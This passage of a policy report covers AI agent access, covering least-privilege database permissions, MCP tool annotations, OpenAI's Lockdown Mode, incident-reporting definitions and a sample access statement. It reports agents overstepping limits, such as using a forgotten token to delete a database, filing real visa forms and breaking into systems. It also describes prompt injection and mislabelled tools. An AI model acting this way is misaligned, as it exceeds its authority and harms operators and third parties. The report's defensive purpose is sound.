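The second stage prevents damage elsewhere in the database but doesn't help with this mistake. Removing the agent's right to delete helps the customers most.

In the last stage, the agent's account needs only two permissions, which an administrator could grant with these commands:

```
GRANT SELECT ON customers TO agent;
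GRANT INSERT ON proposed_changes TO agent;
```

The agent can read the customer table and add rows to a table of proposals. It can't edit a proposal afterwards, so it can't change one the manager has already approved. Separate software applies the approved changes with its own credential, which can archive customers but can't delete them. That credential must be stored where the agent can't read it, or the agent could find and use it, as the PocketOS agent did with a forgotten token.

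Each proposal should contain the exact list of customers, not just the query that found them, because the query might select different people if the software ran it again after approval. The proposal should also show the total and any customers who have active contracts. "Archive 1,840 of 2,500 customers, including 300 with active contracts" is much easier to question than a database command.

The agent can still leak customer data, because it can read the whole table. The company could reduce this risk by hiding payment details from the agent's account and blocking its network access. Anthropic says a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that writes to a live system.

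In the earlier invented example, the agent caused $80,000 of unrecovered damage over 10,000 tasks because half of the damage was permanent. Suppose archiving instead of deleting reduces the permanent share to 5%. The expected loss then falls to $8,000, even if the manager approves every proposal without reading it.

If the manager reads every proposal and stops half of the harmful ones, the loss falls by another $4,000. But at one minute per proposal and $40 an hour, reading all 10,000 would cost about $6,700, which is more than it saves. The company could instead let the software apply small proposals automatically and send the manager only those that affect more than 20 customers. If there were 500 of these, reading them would take about eight hours and cost about $330. The manager would also be more likely to notice the one that archives three-quarters of the company's customers.

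## What should be disclosed about an agent's access?

An agent's operator should disclose what the agent can read and change, whose credentials it uses, and which of its actions are irreversible. Developers publish a lot about their models but much less about what an agent can affect once a customer connects it to real systems. Most existing disclosure is voluntary.

### Who needs to know what

A user about to connect a tool needs one or two facts, such as whether a calendar connection can only read meetings or can also cancel them.

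A company needs more information, because it combines tools and has to deal with the result. Before deploying an agent, it should know whether each tool uses the employee's own login or a shared administrator key, whether the supplier can add functions later, and what the logs will record. NIST notes that existing logs are enough to monitor some tools, while others need new methods. A database can record every deleted row, but a record of a browser agent's clicks may not show what changed on another company's website.

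No single company can supply the market-wide figures that researchers and regulators need, such as how many agents can make payments and how often those payments go wrong.

A disclosure should state what an agent can reach, because readers can't learn that from a description of its task. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. A disclosure that the model could submit forms on live public websites could have warned readers of this risk, while "fills in practice forms" would have correctly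 described only its task.

### Tool labels in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had a place for this kind of warning since its March 2025 revision. A server can attach labels, called annotations, to each tool it offers. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog gives four labels about a tool's behaviour, with these defaults:

| Field | Meaning when true | Default |
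|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not just add them | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as web search does | true |

If a developer adds no labels, a host that follows the worst-case defaults should treat the tool as one that can write, may destroy data, isn't safe to repeat and has contact with the outside world. The developer of a search tool for internal documents has to set `readOnlyHint` to true and `openWorldHint` to false for such a host to treat the tool as less risky.

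The label for repeated calls matters when a call is interrupted. If the connection drops just after a payment tool has sent $500, the harness may have no confirmation that the money went out, and a second call could send another $500. Archiving the same customer twice does no such harm, because the customer stays archived. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation for C#, this label is mostly relevant to tools that change something.

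All four names end in "Hint" because the labels may be wrong. Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for Java programmers, warns that even a tool's title may not describe it faithfully. It says clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. The server's developer writes both the label and the code behind the tool, and the host normally has access only to the label. A malicious developer could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, hoping that the host will run it without asking the user. An honest developer could also leave a tool wrongly marked as read-only by adding a delete option and forgetting to change the label.

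A host can still make some use of untrusted labels. If a label marks a tool as destructive, the host can require the user's approval before running it. If the label is false, the only harm is an unnecessary approval request. The host should never skip a check because a label marks a tool as safe, unless the host's operator trusts the server or has inspected the code.

Even honest labels leave out a lot. Each label applies to a whole tool, so "run_query" must be labeled destructive even if a particular call only counts customers. Whether a tool destroys or only adds is also a poor guide to harm. An email tool only adds a message to someone's inbox, so its developer could truthfully set `destructiveHint` to false, even though nobody can take the message back. No field records whether the tool logs in as an ordinary employee or as an administrator. And because each label describes one tool,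 the labels don't show users which combinations of tools are dangerous.

Developers had filed five proposals for new annotations by March 2026. A Model Context Protocol interest group has since taken up six proposals and is reviewing whether the four existing annotations are adequate. It is also considering runtime annotations, which could let a label depend on the call. That would help with "run_query" and with shells, but a host would still have to decide whether to trust the server's labels.

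### Risk labels and Lockdown Mode

A product's maker can label its features more reliably because it knows what they do. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for a short list of features in ChatGPT, Codex and the company's Atlas browser. The main concern is prompt injection through features that use the network.

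OpenAI gives the example of Codex. A developer who wants the agent to look up documentation can give it internet access on a settings screen. The label appears there with an explanation of what will change, what risks that may bring and when the access is appropriate. The developer can also restrict the agent to listed websites and certain types of web request on the same screen, and so can act on the warning immediately.

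The label applies to the feature, so it is the same for a student's hobby project and a bank's payment software. OpenAI plans to remove it once security advances have "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use", but the announcement gives no test or threshold. Publishing attack success rates from before and after those advances would let customers judge OpenAI's decision.

Lockdown Mode, an optional setting, goes further by turning off or limiting features an attacker could use to get data out of ChatGPT. Web browsing works only from saved copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. As of June 2026, the mode also restricted images in responses, deep research, agent mode, live connectors and file downloads, among other features. Images are restricted because loading one from the web can leak private text.

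OpenAI first offered Lockdown Mode to large organisations, schools and healthcare providers, and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI considers it unnecessary for most users. Administrators can choose which apps, and which actions within those apps, remain available in the mode.

Even people who never turn the mode on can use the list of restricted features to see which ones OpenAI couldn't guarantee would keep data from leaking out. But the list covers only data theft, and access carries other dangers. A saved web page can still contain hidden instructions or false claims, and an app an administrator has left available might still let ChatGPT change records.

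### What developers publish about tests with tools

In system cards, developers describe a model or product and report the results of safety tests. The best cards now give separate results for different kinds of access. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, reports prompt injection results separately for tool use, coding and computer use, which shows differences that one overall figure would have hidden.

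These results apply to the setup the developer tested. A customer may use the same model with another harness, ten more tools and an administrator's password. A result is therefore much more useful if the system card lists the tools, their permissions, the active safeguards and the number of attempts per scenario. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent did some of this by describing what the agent's terminal could reach at launch.

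Many products have no such results available to the public. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, examined public information about 30 prominent agents. It found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

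The Index counts what developers publish, so it can't show how many of them test their agents privately. Some developers build on another company's model and may rely on that company's system card. This is a weak substitute, because that company may never have tested the model with the tools in the finished product.

### Monitoring public tool repositories

Governments can learn something about agents' access without asking companies to disclose it. Stein proposes that they monitor the public sites where developers publish MCP servers, which were also the source for the census of 177,436 tools. A trial project with the UK government's financial authorities tested this approach on tools that make payments.

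Watching GitHub for new tools could give regulators early warning of what mainstream assistants will be able to do. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared there on 5 December 2024, about four months before Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its own assistant in April 2025 and eight months before OpenAI did the same in August. This is one example that Stein picked, and many published tools presumably never reach a mainstream product, so a regulator would also need to know how often such warnings are false.

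Download records show roughly where people use the tools. Stein traced the internet addresses behind downloads from PyPI, one of the two package collections in the census, and found that about half of usage was in the United States, a fifth in Western Europe and a twentieth in China. The most used server for high-stakes actions within a single country executes financial trades, mainly in Cyprus. A financial regulator could follow up on this pattern. However, PyPI mostly serves Western users, and some people may download packages through rented servers in other countries.

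Repository monitoring can't show which bank uses a tool, or with what credentials or spending limit. A regulator can use it to decide what to ask a bank, but the bank has to supply those details. The method also misses private connectors, which large companies are likely to use for their most sensitive systems. Some regulators already monitor how heavily critical organisations depend on a few language models. Stein suggests also monitoring the tools those organisations use, which would fill part of the gap but require their cooperation.

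### What counts as an incident

After agents under test carried out break-ins over the summer, including the one at Hugging Face, the US government turned to incident reporting. In October 2026, according to Hoefer, the White House's AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later, it asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for these disclosures. The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten key practices for managing such incidents.

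The practices are voluntary. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The last three deal with reporting:

- Coordinate with affected parties.
- Notify the government.
- Share information publicly.

Developers should set criteria and severity scores for incidents in advance and open a channel for outsiders to report them. Hugging Face could have used such a channel in July, when it knew that agents had broken in but not whose agents they were.

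The document covers what it calls "SI control incidents", a name it uses because "super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI. In these incidents, agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. An action counts even if it affects no one outside the organisation. It could be a break-in, an unauthorised payment or the movement of a machine.

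"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to do it. The definition therefore treats actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. Such an action may still be a cybersecurity incident, which NIST defines partly as something that endangers information or a computer system "without lawful authority". The two definitions lead to different results for three kinds of accident described earlier:

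| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent uses a forgotten token to delete a live database | Yes | Probably |
| An agent follows hidden instructions and emails out a price list | No, because an attacker directed it | Yes |
| A manager asks an agent to remove inactive customers, and it also deletes 300 with annual contracts | Probably not | Probably not |

The deletion of the contract customers might not meet either definition. The manager asked for a deletion, the agent had permission to delete, and it bypassed no security measure. The agent arguably exceeded the task's implicit scope, but a company that didn't want to report the loss could easily argue that it hadn't. Such mistakes may be the most common way agents with real access do damage, so a reporting system built on these definitions might miss many of them.

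The agencies don't describe control incidents consistently either. In a press release, NSA (2026) describes them as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". The manager never intended to lose the contract customers, so that wording seems to cover that loss. But it could exclude an agent that escapes its sandbox without any real-world impact, which the full definition includes.

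The practices also cover near-misses, meaning events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without causing one. An agent's attempt to delete a live database would probably qualify if a guard program blocked it. Reports of near-misses would reveal dangerous behavior before a safeguard fails, but only if developers record blocked attempts.

### Who has to report

The MCP labels, OpenAI's risk labels and the October practices are all voluntary. Some incident reporting is mandatory, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds important gaps in it. California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government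 evaluators, AI companies and the companies that agents had broken into.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies still decide what to report after a breakout, and when and how to report it. The task force's demand for immediate disclosure could change this, depending on the process Michael designs and whether companies face consequences for ignoring the demand.

An issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes between companies' formal reports to governments about danger and voluntary information sharing. For example, a developer might voluntarily brief an agency about a new capability or an early test result, on terms they both agree on. This suits uncertain findings, which a company might keep to itself if every conversation counted as an official report. It is a poor way to learn about accidents, because companies have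 the least reason to volunteer the most embarrassing ones.

Companies also can't disclose escapes they haven't noticed. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that many researchers at leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. That figure is a guess, but METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models in testing, because there is too much data for people to read. The October practices warn against relying on AI monitors alone and recommend independent outside auditors. Critics quoted by Johnson want more established security firms to do the auditing, instead of the few small research organisations that do it now.

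Rules aimed at leading developers also leave out agents that run on downloaded models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) respond to new regulation in New York State by calling for independent incident reporting on open models and agents. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices, that adapts its strategy as it spreads. The developer of an open model would have no logs of such an attack, so the first report would have to come from a victim or an outside researcher.

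It isn't settled who should report ordinary business accidents. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the issues that still need clarifying. When a coding agent deletes a customer's database, the model's developer, the maker of the coding tool and the hosting company may each hold part of the record.

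### A one-page access statement

An access statement would put the main facts about one deployed agent on a single page. Suppose the company with 2,500 customers uses a coding agent to fix bugs in its online shop. The details below are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Shop coding agent, configuration 14, checked on 1 December 2026 |
| Purpose | Fixes reported bugs and proposes code changes |
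| Can read | The shop's private code, and public bug reports that anyone can write |
| Can change | Its own copy of the code, and comments on public bug reports |
| General-purpose tools | A shell, inside a sandbox |
| Network | The code-hosting site and one software library, with everything else blocked |
| Credentials it holds | One token for the shop's code, which expires after eight hours |
| Credentials it could find | None found in a search on 1 December |
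| Hardest action to reverse | Posting private code in a public comment |
| Needs a person's approval | Every public comment, and every change to the live shop |
| If the sandbox failed | It could contact the server that updates the live shop |
| Records and shutdown | Every tool call, kept for 90 days, and the engineer on duty can stop it |
| Tests with these tools | 200 prompt injection attempts, with six forbidden actions attempted and none completed |
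| Next review | 1 March 2027, or whenever a tool, credential or permission changes |

The agent reads outsiders' text, has access to private code and can post in public. This combination is the lethal trifecta, a danger that appears only when the rows are read together. Approval for public comments is therefore the most important safeguard on the page, and the company should be slow to remove it.

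The tests found no completed violations in 200 attempts, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The six attempted actions show that the model sometimes failed to resist, so the company would be relying on its outer controls to block them.

Software could fill in several rows from the agent's settings, including its network rules and how long its token lasts. Other rows need someone to investigate. Finding stray passwords requires searching every folder the agent can open, and working out what happens if the sandbox fails requires knowing what else is on the same network.

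A user might see only what the agent can change and which action is hardest to reverse, while the security team sees the whole page. If many companies used the same categories, regulators could combine their statements. The NIST tool taxonomies could supply some of these categories, and outsiders could report flaws using the same categories.

### Objections to publishing access

A full statement would help an attacker. The row about a failed sandbox identifies the server worth attacking, and the list of approved sites shows where stolen data could go. Companies should keep these details internal and publish only the kinds of access an agent has. But secrecy protects widely sold products less than it seems to, because an attacker can buy the same agent and examine it. The researcher who stole files through Claude Cowork used Anthropic's own address, which anyone could have guessed Cowork was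 allowed to contact.

Statements also go out of date, and an old one can be worse than none if a manager relies on it and believes an agent is still read-only. If an agent uses 12 outside tools and each has a 5% chance of changing in a given month, there is a 46% chance that at least one changes. A quarterly review would often be too late. The harness could compare the current tools and permissions with the statement each time the agent starts, and refuse to load anything that isn't on it. That would catch a new tool or a changed description, but not a server that changes what a tool does without changing its description.

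The strongest objection to disclosure is that people won't read it. Claude Code users approve nearly every permission request, and they may click past a warning label just as easily. Users see a label on a settings screen much less often than a permission request, so they may pay more attention to it. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on whether its labels change what people do. The company could test this by showing the label to a random half of users and comparing how many in each group turn on internet access, and how many of those limit it to listed sites.

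Disclosure can still help users who don't read it. A company can refuse to buy an agent that comes without an access statement, and its security team can read the statement once for 500 employees. Software can also enforce parts of the statement. If it lists which tools read private files and which send data out, a harness could use that list to stop an agent from using both in one session, even if nobody in the company had read it.
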